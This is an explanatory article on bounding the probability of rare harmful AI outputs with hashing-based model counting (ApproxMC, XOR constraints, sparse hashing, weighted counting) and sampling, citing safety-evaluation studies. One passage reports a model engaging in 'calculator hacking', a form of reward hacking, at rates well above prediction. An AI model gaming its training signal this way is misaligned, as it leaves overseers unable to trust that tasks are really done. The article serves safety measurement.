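# Model counting by hashing and importance sampling as ways to bound the probability of catastrophic AI behavior

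## What is a tail estimate, and why is ordinary testing not enough?

A tail estimate is an estimate of the probability of an event too rare to appear in ordinary testing. For a large neural network, such as the language model behind a chatbot, the event is a harmful behavior that the network almost never shows. Two bodies of work offer ways to estimate its probability. Approximate model counting, from the study of logic and algorithms, combines random hashing with a program that solves logical formulas. Rare-event simulation, from statistics, mainly uses importance sampling and splitting, which make the rare event common in a simulation and then correct the estimate for that change.

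The probability has no meaning until someone has fixed an input distribution (the probability distribution from which inputs to the model come) and a judge (the rule or model that decides whether an output counts as harmful). A failure is then an input or output on which the harmful behavior occurs. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, write the input distribution as D, the model as M and the judge as a function C that returns 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The quantity to estimate is

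p = Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D.

The value of p depends on D and C as well as on the model, so "the failure probability of the model" is always shorthand for its failure probability under a particular D and C.

### Random inputs and random outputs

In Wu and Hilton's version of the problem, the input is random and the model is deterministic. At each step the model outputs the token (a word or piece of a word) with the highest score, so the same input always leads to the same output. p is then the probability that an input drawn from D leads to failure.

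In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) hold the prompt fixed and let the output vary. Chatbots normally pick each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so one prompt can produce thousands of different answers. A prompt's query risk is their term for the chance that an answer to it is harmful. They took 313 harmful requests from a benchmark called StrongREJECT and gave them to five small open models with safety training, without trying to trick the models. A judge model scored each answer on a five-step scale from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per request, always choosing the most likely token, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. With 10,000 random answers per request, 74% got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five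 by this measure, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

The two versions are mathematically the same problem. Software that picks tokens at random uses random bits to do so, and Hilton (2025) pointed out in *Low probability estimation* that those bits can be counted as part of the input. The model is then deterministic, and D covers pairs of a prompt and a string of bits.

The difference still matters in practice, because very different models can have the same overall failure probability, which is the average of the query risk over all the prompts people send. Suppose model A always fails on one prompt in a million and never on the others, while model B fails one time in a million on every prompt. Both have p = 10⁻⁶. A tester who keeps repeating a single prompt will eventually see B fail, but will see A fail only if that prompt is one A always fails on. No filter on prompts would lower B's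 failure rate.

### Why rare failures still happen

The expected number of failures is the number of queries times p. This holds even if failures come in clusters, because expectations add whether or not the events are independent. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports 2,627 million messages a day in late June 2025 on ChatGPT's consumer plans alone. No newer official daily count seems to be public, but traffic has very likely grown. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, and OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) puts the number of people using it at more than a billion. An outside estimate in EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) comes to about two billion sessions a day in September 2026, and a session can contain many messages.

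If we take the 2025 count as a cautious figure, a failure with a one-in-a-million chance per message would happen about 2,600 times a day. At one in a billion, it would happen two or three times a day, and at one in a trillion, about once a year.

The expected number of failures is easy to confuse with the probability of at least one. Angell and colleagues consider a smaller case, a million queries a day with a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ each, and correctly calculate one expected failure a day. But they mistakenly equate this with the chance of at least one failure, which is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%, if the queries are independent. Multiplying the number of queries by the failure probability approximates that chance well only when the product is small.

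Hilton cares about tiny probabilities partly because of volume, but mainly because they can rise a great deal when the inputs change, for instance when somebody is searching for inputs that cause bad behavior.

### What it means for an estimate to be close

Suppose the true probability is 10⁻⁹ and a method estimates 10⁻⁶. The relative error is a factor of a thousand, even though the additive error (the difference between the two) is less than one in a million. On ChatGPT's traffic, the estimate would imply 2,600 failures a day when the true number would be two or three.

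Ordinary testing controls additive error, the difference between the measured failure rate and the true one. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average is likely to fall from its expected value, about 18,400 random samples put the measured rate within one percentage point of the true rate with 95% confidence, whatever the true rate is. This guarantee is nearly useless for rare events, because an estimate of zero also meets it whenever the true rate is below 1%. Wu and Hilton therefore score estimates with a loss that depends only on the ratio of the true probability to the estimated one. In their example, the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and the estimate is 10⁻¹⁰, so the squared difference is negligible but the loss based on the ratio is very large.

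The usual way to promise a small relative error is an (ε, δ) guarantee. Zhang, Ge and Ma (2020), in *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints*, state it for counts, and for a probability p with estimate p̂ it reads

p/(1+ε) ≤ p̂ ≤ (1+ε)p, with probability at least 1 − δ.

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the estimate is within a factor of two of the truth in at least 95% of runs. The 95% refers to the estimation method's random choices, not to how often the model fails. An estimate of zero violates the condition for every ε unless p is zero.

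A point estimate within a factor of two of the truth bounds p on both sides, but a tester may need only one bound. A single failing input proves a lower bound, because p is at least the probability that D gives to that input. Red-teaming, in which people or programs search for inputs that make a model misbehave, produces lower bounds of this kind. A claim of safety requires an upper bound, a number that p does not exceed, which is much harder to get because it must account for all the inputs nobody tried. Unless testers check every input or reason about all of them at once, they can establish an upper bound only at some level of confidence.

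### The price of plain sampling

The obvious method is to draw N inputs independently from D, run the model on each, and count the failures, K. The estimate is p̂ = K/N. K follows a binomial distribution with mean Np and variance Np(1 − p), so the estimate is right on average and its standard error, the typical size of its random error, is √(p(1 − p)/N). Dividing by p gives the relative standard error:

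√((1 − p)/(Np)) ≈ 1/√(Np) for small p.

The accuracy depends only on Np, the number of failures the tester expects to see. A relative standard error of 10% requires Np = 100. At p = 10⁻⁹, this takes N = 10¹¹ samples, or about 38 days of the ChatGPT traffic above. The estimate would then be within 10% of the truth only about 68% of the time. Raising that to 95% takes nearly four times as many samples.

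With far fewer than 1/p samples the estimate is almost always exactly zero. Wu and Hilton note that it then cannot tell 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰. A run without failures does, however, give an upper bound. If the true probability is p, the chance that n independent samples are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0.

For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the true probability were higher than 3/n, a run with no failures would have had less than a 5% chance. Statisticians call this 95% upper bound the rule of three. To certify that p is below 10⁻⁹, a tester needs about three billion samples without a failure.

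| p | Failures at 2.6 billion messages a day | Samples for 10% relative standard error | Clean samples to certify a rate below p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | about 2,600 a day | 10⁸ | 3 × 10⁶ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 2 or 3 a day | 10¹¹ | 3 × 10⁹ |
| 10⁻¹² | about 1 a year | 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10¹² |

Certifying takes fewer samples than estimating in the table only because the table assumes that the run has no failures. A model whose true failure probability is exactly 10⁻⁹ has a 5% chance of producing three billion samples without a failure. A model that is ten times safer would still fail at least once in about a quarter of such runs, and a single failure raises the upper bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in a million would also produce far more false alarms than real failures at these rates.

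For about a quarter of the requests in Angell and colleagues' experiment, Llama-3.1-8B gave no harmful answer in 10,000 tries. By the same rule, this shows only, with 95% confidence, that the query risk for each of these requests is at most 3 in 10,000.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI can use plain sampling from its own data to test an unreleased model. The method takes real conversations with an older model, cuts each one off after a user's message, has the unreleased model write the next reply, and has a grader model label that reply. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments and set the detection threshold for a new kind of misbehavior at about 0.003% of traffic, or 3 in 100,000. A behavior just under that threshold would occur almost 79,000 times in a day of 2.6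 billion messages. If all 1.3 million conversations had been used to test one model and had shown no failures, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 2.3 in a million, or some 6,000 failures a day.

For behaviors common enough to measure, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. That is useful, and the researchers' comparison with earlier test suites suggests it is better than what developers had before. The largest miss for the model GPT-5.4 was calculator hacking, a form of reward hacking (gaming the training signal instead of doing the task). The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, a factor of 21 higher. The researchers attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which more samples would not have fixed. The formula 1/√(Np) accounts only for random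 sampling error and assumes that the tester is sampling from the right distribution.

### From sampling to counting

Model counting starts from a different description of the same probability. A logical formula combines variables, each of which is either true or false, using "and", "or" and "not". Zhang and colleagues give a small example, here with the variables renamed a and b:

(a or not b) and (b or not a).

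Each bracket is a clause, a set of alternatives at least one of which must be true. A formula made of clauses joined by "and" is in conjunctive normal form, the standard input format for the programs discussed here. An assignment makes each variable true or false, so two variables have four possible assignments. This formula is true only when a and b are both true or both false, so two of the four assignments satisfy it.

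The satisfiability problem (SAT) is to decide whether a formula has any satisfying assignment. A SAT solver is a program that finds one or proves that none exists. Model counting (#SAT) is the problem of finding how many satisfying assignments a formula has. The name comes from logic, where a satisfying assignment is also called a "model", a meaning unrelated to neural networks. For the example, the answer to SAT is "yes" and the answer to #SAT is 2.

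Counting solutions appears to be much harder than deciding whether one exists. #SAT is #P-complete, so a fast method for it would yield a fast method for counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are quick to check. #SAT stays hard even for monotone formulas, which contain no "not", although deciding those is trivial because setting every variable to true satisfies them.

To get from a count to a probability, suppose the input to a network is a string of n bits, and F is a formula that is true for exactly those inputs on which the network fails. There are 2ⁿ possible inputs. If all are equally likely, each has probability 1/2ⁿ, and adding up the failing ones gives

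p = #F / 2ⁿ,

where #F is the number of satisfying assignments. In the two-variable example this is 2/4, or one half. Since 2ⁿ is known exactly, a count that is right within a factor of 1+ε gives a probability that is right within the same factor, and an (ε, δ) guarantee carries over unchanged. Formulas that describe a program usually have extra variables for its intermediate steps. In that case one counts only the distinct settings of the input bits, a variant that Zhang and colleagues list as projected model counting. They also describe weighted model counting, in which each variable has its own probability of being true, so that the bits need not be fair coin flips. They do remain independent of one another, though, which the words of a real prompt are not.

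With 100 input bits and 2⁷⁰ failing inputs, the failure probability p is 2⁻³⁰, a little under one in a billion. A tester sampling at random would need about a billion draws, on average, to find the first failure. The failing inputs number more than 10²¹, too many to list, so a usable method has to find how many there are without listing them.

In approximate model counting, a researcher writes the failure as a logical formula, runs a SAT solver on randomly altered versions of the formula, and estimates the number of failing inputs from the solver's answers. Rare-event simulation doesn't require a formula. The researcher runs the network on samples chosen to make failures common, then corrects the result for how the samples were chosen.

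## How does random hashing turn counting into a search problem?

A SAT solver can't list 2⁷⁰ failing inputs, but it can often list sixty or seventy. Random hashing therefore adds random conditions to the formula, each of which removes about half of the remaining solutions, until few enough are left to list. Doubling the number left once for each condition added gives an estimate of the original count.

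### Six solutions and a parity check

Suppose a formula over four bits a, b, c and d is true when exactly two of them are 1. Eight clauses express this by requiring any three of the bits to include at least one 1 and at least one 0. The six solutions are 1100, 1010, 1001, 0110, 0101 and 0011.

An XOR constraint requires a chosen set of bits to contain an even, or an odd, number of ones. To draw one at random, we flip a coin for each bit to decide whether it joins the set, and one more coin to decide between even and odd. If the set is a and b and the last coin gives "odd", four of the six solutions pass (1010, 1001, 0110 and 0101), and doubling gives an estimate of 8. If the last coin had given "even", the other two solutions would have passed and the estimate would have been 4. If we keep the "odd" constraint and add a second, that b and c contain an odd number of ones, only 1010 and 0101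 pass both, and 2 × 4 is again 8.

With four bits there are only 32 possible constraints, so we can check them all.

| Bits in the chosen set | Number of constraints | Solutions that pass |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 6 if even, 0 if odd |
| one or three | 16 | 3 |
| two | 12 | 2 if even, 4 if odd |
| all four | 2 | 6 if even, 0 if odd |

On average, three of the six solutions pass, so doubling the number that pass gives the right count on average. A single draw can still be far off. Every solution here has an even number of ones, so a parity constraint on all four bits keeps all six or none, and doubling gives 12 or 0.

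### How many solutions land in a cell

S is the set of solutions of a formula with n input bits, and |S| is the number of solutions. A cell is the set of assignments that satisfy m random XOR constraints. The sets of bits chosen for the constraints divide all 2ⁿ assignments among 2ᵐ possible cells, some of which may be empty, and the coin flips that set each constraint's parity to even or odd pick one cell.

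A given assignment satisfies a random constraint with probability 1/2, because whichever bits are in the chosen set, the last coin makes the required parity match the assignment's half the time. Two different assignments x and y both satisfy it with probability 1/4. They differ in at least one position, and moving that bit into or out of the chosen set flips the parity of exactly one of them, so half of all sets give x and y equal parities and half give them opposite ones. Both can satisfy the constraint only when their parities are equal, and then the required parity matches theirs half the time.

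This property is called pairwise independence, meaning that any two distinct inputs land in cells independently and uniformly. It is part of a wider technique called universal hashing, which Stinson, in *Universal hash families and the leftover hash lemma*, dates to work by Carter and Wegman in 1979. With random XORs, any three distinct inputs also land independently, but some sets of four do not. In the toy example, the solutions 1010, 1001, 0110 and 0101 sum to 0000 modulo 2, so an even number of them always passes, and whether any three pass determines whether the fourth does.

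Let X be the number of solutions in the cell. Each solution is there with probability 2⁻ᵐ, so the expected number is

μ = E[X] = |S| / 2ᵐ.

For pairwise independent events, the variance of the total is the sum of the separate variances:

Var[X] = |S| · 2⁻ᵐ · (1 − 2⁻ᵐ) ≤ μ.

In the toy example with one constraint this is 6 × ½ × ½ = 1.5, which is also what the table gives. Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds the chance of a large deviation using only the variance, then yields

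Pr[|X − μ| ≥ tμ] ≤ 1/(t²μ).

For an (ε, δ) guarantee, we set t = ε/(1+ε), because a count that differs from μ by at most tμ is also within a factor of 1+ε of μ. At ε = 0.8 and μ = 64, the bound on the probability of failure is 7.9%. So if a cell is expected to hold 64 solutions, multiplying its actual count by the number of cells gives an estimate within a factor of 1.8 of the true total at least 92% of the time.

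A cell is a random sample of the inputs, described by m short equations. If the expected number of failures in a cell is μ, the standard deviation of that number is at most √μ, so the relative standard error is at most 1/√μ. Plain sampling has a similar relative standard error, about 1/√(Np) when it expects Np failures. Hashing has no statistical advantage over plain sampling, but it may save computation, because a solver may find the failures in the cell without running the network on every input in it.

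### Asking only whether the cell is empty

*A Complexity Theoretic Approach to Randomness* (Sipser, 1983) introduced hashing as a way to estimate the size of a set. In the same year, Larry Stockmeyer turned it into a method for approximate counting. He assumed an oracle that instantly answers whether a formula has a solution, and asked how many times a counting algorithm would need to query it.

We test whether F still has a solution after we add l random XORs. *Approximating Pareto Frontiers in Stochastic Multi-Objective Optimization via Hashing and Randomization* (Li, Jiang and Xue, 2026) uses this test for planning under uncertainty. By the formulas above, if |S| is at most a quarter of 2ˡ, the expected number of solutions in the cell is at most 1/4, so the chance of finding any is at most 1/4. If |S| is at least four times 2ˡ, the expected number is at least 4, and by Chebyshev's inequality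 the chance of an empty cell is at most 1/4. Repeating the test and taking the majority answer makes either error as rare as we like. Between these two sizes we learn little from the answer, so the test locates |S| only to within a factor of about four either way.

Stockmeyer proved that about log n yes-or-no questions are enough for fixed ε and δ, and that no method can use fewer. The lower bound comes from counting the possible estimates. With 100 input bits and ε = 0.8, a counter needs at least 59 different estimates to cover the range from 1 to 2¹⁰⁰, and choosing among 59 takes at least six yes-or-no answers. A real SAT solver provides more information, because it also returns a solution when there is one. Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Approximate Model Counting*, proved that the number of questions must still grow like log n, up to a much smaller factor of log log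 n, even if the solver returns a uniformly random solution every time.

Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani used random XORs in 1986 to cut a set of solutions down to exactly one. Pairwise independence gives

Pr[X = 1] ≥ μ − μ²,

and for any |S| of at least one, some m puts μ between 1/3 and 2/3. With that m, exactly one solution survives with probability at least 2/9. Nobody knows |S| in advance, but there are only n + 1 values of m to guess from, so a random guess still succeeds with probability at least 2/(9(n+1)). It follows that a fast method for formulas with at most one solution would give a fast randomized method for all formulas. Li and colleagues trace today's hashing-based counters back to this result.

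A factor of four is too coarse for most purposes. Stockmeyer reduced the error by joining k copies of the formula, each with its own variables. The joint formula has |S|ᵏ solutions, so the k-th root of an estimate that is off by a factor of four is off by a factor of 4^(1/k). Three copies bring the error below a factor of 1.8, and 15 copies bring it below 1.1. But with 15 copies the solver must handle a formula 15 times as large, and solvers are very sensitive to size.

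For about twenty years, solvers were too weak to make counting by hashing practical. According to Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi's handbook chapter *Approximate Model Counting*, that changed in 2006, when Gomes, Sabharwal and Selman combined random XORs with a modern SAT solver. Their program could handle much larger problems than before, but users had to choose its parameters well, which was sometimes hard. It also gave only upper or lower bounds on the count, without guaranteeing that they were tight.

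### ApproxMC, step by step

*A Scalable Approximate Model Counter* (Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi, 2013) introduced ApproxMC, a program that removes both limits. It leaves the formula at its original size and gets its accuracy by counting several dozen solutions in a cell, whereas the earlier test only checked whether a cell had any. The steps below follow the current version of the algorithm, whose core dates from 2016.

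The user supplies a formula, the list of input bits, ε and δ. ApproxMC first computes a threshold for what counts as a small cell:

threshold = 9.84 · (1 + ε/(1+ε)) · (1 + 1/ε)².

At ε = 0.8 this is about 72. At ε = 0.1 it is about 1,300, because the threshold grows roughly as 1/ε².

Next, ApproxMC uses the solver to find solutions to the original formula, without any XORs, up to the threshold. The solver finds one solution, adds a clause that rules it out, and looks for another. In the toy example, the clause that rules out 1010 is (not a or b or not c or d). If the formula has extra variables for intermediate steps, the new clause includes only the input bits, so that each failing input counts once. If the solver runs out of solutions before it reaches the threshold, ApproxMC returns the exact count.

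Otherwise ApproxMC draws a list of n − 1 random XOR constraints and looks for the smallest m for which the first m constraints leave a small cell. The 2013 version drew fresh constraints for every m and tried m = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The later version, which *Constrained Counting and Sampling* (Meel, 2017) describes in detail, keeps one list for every m. Each added constraint can then only remove solutions, so the count never rises as m grows. This lets ApproxMC double m until the cell is small, then repeatedly halve the interval that contains the smallest such m. The number of solver calls therefore grows with the logarithm of n, rather than in proportion to n as in the 2013 version.

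The estimate from one run is the number of solutions in the small cell times 2ᵐ.

The Chebyshev bound doesn't by itself show that this estimate is good, because ApproxMC chooses m after looking at the counts. An unusually empty cell could end the search too early and give an estimate that is far too low. Meel's proof deals with this by fixing a reference value m*, the largest m for which a cell still has an expected size of at least 4.92(1 + 1/ε)², or about 25 at ε = 0.8. The expected size at m* is then somewhere between 25 and 50, and 72 is the top of the acceptable range for a cell with an expected size of 50. A search that gets as far as m* and finds an acceptable count there will therefore stop. The proof adds up the ways a run can fail:

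| What goes wrong | Probability at most |
|---|---|
| The search stops three or more steps before m* | 1.6% |
| The cell two steps before m* is far too empty | 4.8% |
| The cell one step before m* is far too empty | 9.2% |
| The cell at m* is outside the acceptable range | 20.3% |

The total is just under 36%, so a single run is not much use alone. But the median of many runs is wrong only if at least half of them are. With nine independent runs, the chance that five or more fail is at most 18.9%, which is low enough for δ = 0.2. An average would not work as well, because a single run with a wildly wrong m could ruin it.

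This gives the main theorem. For any formula, ApproxMC's estimate of |S| meets the (ε, δ) guarantee, and the number of solver calls is at most proportional to log n · log(1/δ) / ε². The theorem holds however the solutions are arranged, because all the randomness is in the XORs. *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* (Tan, Yang et al., 2024) proves the guarantee in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and corrects minor flaws in the earlier analysis.

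ApproxMC's estimates are usually much more accurate than its theorem guarantees. Chakraborty and colleagues ran the 2013 version with ε = 0.75 and δ = 0.1 on more than 200 formulas. An exact counter could finish 95 of them within 20 hours, and ApproxMC's estimates for all 95 were within the guaranteed factor of 1.75. The total error was about 3% of the total count. On Meel's benchmarks, the later version's typical error was about 2%, where the guarantee allowed 80%. These comparisons only cover formulas that an exact counter can solve. Harder formulas have no exact count to check the estimate against, so the reason to believe the estimate is the theorem.

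ApproxMC used to need many runs for high confidence. At ε = 0.8, it took 21 runs for δ = 0.1 and 117 for δ = 0.001. *Rounding Meets Approximate Model Counting* (Yang and Meel, 2023) cut these numbers to 5 and 19 by rounding the counts in a way that makes either overestimates or underestimates much rarer. This helps because the median is too low only if at least half of the runs are too low, and too high only if at least half are too high, so errors in opposite directions don't combine to make it wrong.

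Another line of work goes back to yes-or-no questions. Ge, Ma and colleagues (2017), in *A New Probabilistic Algorithm for Approximate Model Counting*, estimate how often d random XORs leave no solutions at all, and solve for |S| in

Pr[no solutions left] ≈ (1 − 2⁻ᵈ)^|S|.

This avoids listing solutions, and it did well in Ge and colleagues' experiments. But the formula would be exact only if all the solutions passed or failed independently, and they state that they can't prove it for XORs. In the toy example with one XOR, the formula predicts an empty cell 1 time in 64, but the table gives 2 in 32, four times as often. With two XORs the figures are much closer: the formula gives 17.8% and the table 19.9%. The method works in the range where cells are empty about half the time, so the error may well be small in practice. Still, a guarantee that rests on an unproved approximation is weaker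 than ApproxMC's, and for safety claims the stronger guarantee seems worth the extra work of listing solutions.

### A hundred bits and 2⁷⁰ failures

The earlier example has 100 input bits and 2⁷⁰ failing inputs, so p is 2⁻³⁰, or about 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. With ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, the threshold is 72 and nine runs are enough.

In the first run, ApproxMC finds 72 solutions without any XORs and starts to search for m. It tries 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 constraints, and each time the solver reaches the threshold. With 64 constraints the expected number of solutions in the cell is 2⁷⁰/2⁶⁴ = 64, give or take about 8. Suppose the solver finds 61 and then proves that there are no more. ApproxMC tries 48, 56, 60, 62 and 63 constraints, finds that all of these leave too many solutions, and settles on 64. The estimate is

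61 × 2⁶⁴ ≈ 1.13 × 10²¹ failing inputs,

and dividing by 2¹⁰⁰ gives p̂ ≈ 8.9 × 10⁻¹⁰, about 5% below the true value. In another run, 64 constraints might leave 75 solutions, and the search would go on to 65 constraints and find something like 37.

The first run tried 12 values of m, with at most 72 solver calls for each. Later runs start from the previous run's m and usually try only two or three values. All nine runs together should take fewer than 3,000 solver calls, which is consistent with Meel's measurements at the same ε and δ. The whole procedure took about 1,200 to 2,300 calls on the formulas in his main table, which have 211 to 486,193 variables.

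Plain sampling needs about five failures to do equally well. In 5 × 2³⁰ draws, or about 5.4 billion, we expect five failures. The estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the truth if the sample contains between three and nine failures, which happens about 84% of the time.

The few thousand solver calls can't be compared directly with the five billion draws, because each draw runs the network once and takes about the same time, while a solver call can take almost any amount of time. Among Meel's benchmarks, a formula with 11,511 variables needed about 0.02 seconds per call, and one with 211 variables needed about nine seconds. In the worst case, a solver has to check the possibilities more or less one at a time. The cell in this example contains 2³⁶ inputs, or about 69 billion, so checking them all would take longer than plain sampling.

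The XORs make the solver's work harder. Each one contains about half of the input bits, or about 50 in this example. Writing a single 50-bit XOR directly as clauses would take 2⁴⁹ clauses, so ApproxMC uses CryptoMiniSat, a solver that handles XORs without expanding them this way. Researchers have also tried sparser XORs, which may weaken the variance bound. The example assumes that all inputs are equally likely, and other input distributions require weighted counting.

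The approach also works for formulas that contain continuous variables as well as discrete ones. *Approximate SMT Counting* (Meel, 2025) presents a counter for such formulas called pact. It counts the settings of the discrete variables for which the formula can be true, and the number of solver calls it makes is again logarithmic.

### Small probabilities, and zero

The failure probability p doesn't appear in the bound on solver calls. The bound depends on the number of input bits, ε and δ. When failures are rarer, S is smaller, and ApproxMC needs fewer XORs to reach a cell with a few dozen solutions. For a network with 100 input bits and the same ε and δ:

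| Failing inputs | p | XORs needed | Draws for plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁹⁰ | 9.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 84 or 85 | about 5,000 |
| 2⁷⁰ | 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 64 or 65 | about 5 × 10⁹ |
| 2⁴⁰ | 8.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 34 or 35 | about 6 × 10¹⁸ |
| 50 | 3.9 × 10⁻²⁹ | none, the count is exact | about 10²⁹ |
| 0 | 0 | none, the count is exact | no random sample is enough |

Almost all of the inputs drawn by plain sampling are harmless. A SAT solver works backwards from the failure condition to the inputs that could meet it, so it doesn't have to run the network on each harmless input. The number of searches stays bounded, but a single search can still be hard when failures are rare. Finding one of 50 failing inputs among 2¹⁰⁰ may take a fraction of a second or longer than anyone can wait, depending on the structure of the formula.

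Random sampling can't give the result in the last row of the table. Before adding any XORs, ApproxMC checks whether the formula has a solution. If the solver proves that it doesn't, no input leads to failure, and p is exactly zero for the network, input bits and judge that the formula describes. This result has no ε or δ because it involves no random choices. The proof does depend on the solver being free of bugs, which is one reason Tan and colleagues built a version that produces certificates. An empty cell found after XORs are added doesn't prove that p is zero, because it may be just an unlucky draw, like the constraint on all four bits in the toy example.

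The need to recognize zero also makes approximate counting hard. An (ε, δ) guarantee requires the estimate to be zero when the count is zero and nonzero otherwise. Any method with this guarantee for all formulas therefore decides, with high probability, whether a formula has a solution, which is the satisfiability problem. If the method always ran in polynomial time, it would be a polynomial-time randomized algorithm for satisfiability, which most computer scientists believe does not exist.

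## What does the hashing guarantee depend on?

ApproxMC's guarantee holds for any formula, provided the solver answers every query correctly and the random XORs spread solutions over the cells evenly enough. A correct count gives the right failure probability only if all inputs are equally likely and each failing input is counted exactly once.

### The solver has to finish

To count the solutions in a cell, ApproxMC needs a list of them and a proof that the list is complete. The listed solutions are easy to check by substituting each one into the formula. The proof is much harder to get, because the solver must rule out every other assignment in the cell. In the example with 100 input bits and 64 XORs, the solver would find 61 failing inputs and then have to rule out the other 69 billion or so.

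If the solver runs out of time after finding 40 of the 61 solutions, then 40 is only a lower bound for that cell. Treating it as the full count would make the estimate about a third too low, so the system would look safer than it is.

Meel found that when ApproxMC timed out on his benchmarks, it had often finished some of its runs. The median of those runs still estimates the count within the same factor, but with less confidence. The bound on the chance that the median falls outside that factor rises from 18.9% with nine runs to about 25% with five and 30% with three.

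The guarantee holds only if the solver's time limit doesn't affect which random draws are kept. In experiments with a weighted counter, Meel gave the solver 2,500 seconds per cell and drew new XORs whenever it ran out of time, so the estimates came only from cells the solver could finish. If fuller cells take longer, discarding them makes the estimate too low. His estimates were within about 4% of the exact counts on average, but he had exact counts only for formulas that another program could solve, and timeouts were probably less common on those.

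### Long XORs and short ones

A SAT solver works largely by fixing some bits and deducing others, but it can deduce nothing from an XOR containing 50 of 100 input bits until it has fixed 49 of those 50. XORs on their own are easy to solve by the elimination method used for ordinary linear equations, but Zhao, Chaturapruek and colleagues (2015) explain in *Closing the Gap Between Short and Long XORs for Model Counting* that they become hard in combination with the formula's clauses.

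An obvious remedy is to include each bit with a probability f below one half, which makes the XORs shorter. The expected number of solutions in a cell is still |S|/2ᵐ, but the variance rises. A random XOR gives the same parity to two solutions that differ in w bits with probability

½ + ½(1 − 2f)ʷ.

At f = ½ this probability is one half for every w. At f = 0.05 it is 0.95 for two solutions that differ in a single bit. If one of them satisfies 64 such XORs, the other does too with probability 0.95⁶⁴, or 3.8%. With long XORs, that probability is 2⁻⁶⁴. Short XORs therefore tend to keep or eliminate similar solutions together.

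Failing inputs may well be similar to one another. Suppose a network with 100 input bits fails exactly when 30 particular bits are all zero. It then has 2⁷⁰ failing inputs, as in the earlier example. At f = 0.05, about one XOR in 36 contains none of the other 70 bits, and such an XOR either keeps all the failing inputs or removes them all. With 64 short XORs, the cell is empty at least 58% of the time, although it holds 64 failing inputs on average. With long XORs, the chance of an empty cell is at most 1.6%. A tester who trusted the short XORs would often conclude that the network is far safer than it is.

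Zhao and colleagues used sets of this shape to find out how short XORs can be. They proved that when the number of XORs grows in proportion to n, their average length must grow at least as fast as log n, and that a length proportional to log n is enough for a method that tests whether cells are empty, which gives an estimate only within a constant factor. ApproxMC needs the variance to stay below a constant times the expected number of solutions in the cell, which is a stronger condition.

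Meel and Akshay (2020), in *Sparse Hashing for Scalable Approximate Model Counting*, found short XORs that meet this condition. They showed that the variance is largest when the solutions are packed tightly together, which let them use known limits on how many close pairs a set of bit strings can contain. Their i-th XOR includes each bit with a probability that falls roughly as (log i)/i, so later XORs are shorter than earlier ones. Their counter, ApproxMC5, keeps the full (ε, δ) guarantee but lists about 10% more solutions per cell.

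The constants in the general proof are too large to use. Even for 10 input bits, the theorem applies only beyond 70 XORs. Meel and Akshay therefore computed usable probabilities numerically, which are close to 1.6 log₂(i+1)/i. At i = 64 this is 0.15, so the XOR contains about 15 of 100 bits instead of 50. In the example above, such an XOR misses all 70 free bits about once in 90,000 draws.

The time this saves varies a lot. Meel and Akshay compared ApproxMC5 with its predecessor, ApproxMC4, on about 1,900 formulas, with a limit of 5,000 seconds each. On a formula with 1,664 input bits and about 2¹⁶⁶³ solutions, ApproxMC5 took 71 seconds and ApproxMC4 did not finish. On one with 174 input bits and about 2⁵⁶ solutions, ApproxMC4 took 4,275 seconds and ApproxMC5 did not finish. Sparse XORs help most when there are many solutions, because only the later XORs are short. Even a rare failure can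 have many solutions. With 1,000 input bits and p = 2⁻³⁰, 2⁹⁷⁰ inputs fail, so sparse XORs would probably help.

### When some inputs are more likely than others

When inputs are not equally likely, weighted counting gives each input a weight equal to its probability and estimates the total weight of the failing inputs. WeightMC, which Meel describes, works much like ApproxMC, but it looks for a cell with a small total weight.

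How much work WeightMC has to do depends on the tilt, the ratio between the largest and smallest weight of any failing input. If we rescale the weights so that the heaviest failing input has weight 1, the variance of a cell's total weight is at most the expected total, and Chebyshev's inequality works as before. But if the tilt is r, the lightest failing inputs weigh only 1/r, so it can take r times as many of them to make up the same total. At ε = 0.8, WeightMC may have to list about 46r solutions in a cell. The user must also supply an upper bound on the tilt, and the guarantee fails if the true tilt is higher.

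Meel used a bound of 5 on the tilt in most of his experiments and argues that the tilt is small in many practical problems. It is probably huge for prompts. Even with 100 independent bits that are each 1 with probability 0.6, the all-ones input is 1.5¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁷, times as likely as the all-zeros input. If the network fails on both, the tilt is at least that large. The probability of a text is a product with one factor for each token, so it can vary just as widely.

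Another approach turns weighted counting back into ordinary counting. Suppose an input bit x is 1 with probability 5/16. The formula

a₁ and (a₂ or (a₃ and a₄))

is true for exactly 5 of the 16 settings of its four variables. If we add these variables to the original formula and require x to be true exactly when this small formula is, then x = 1 occurs in 5 ways and x = 0 in 11. Dividing the new count by 16 gives the weighted count. Meel calls these small formulas chain formulas, and they exist for every probability of the form k/2ᵐ.

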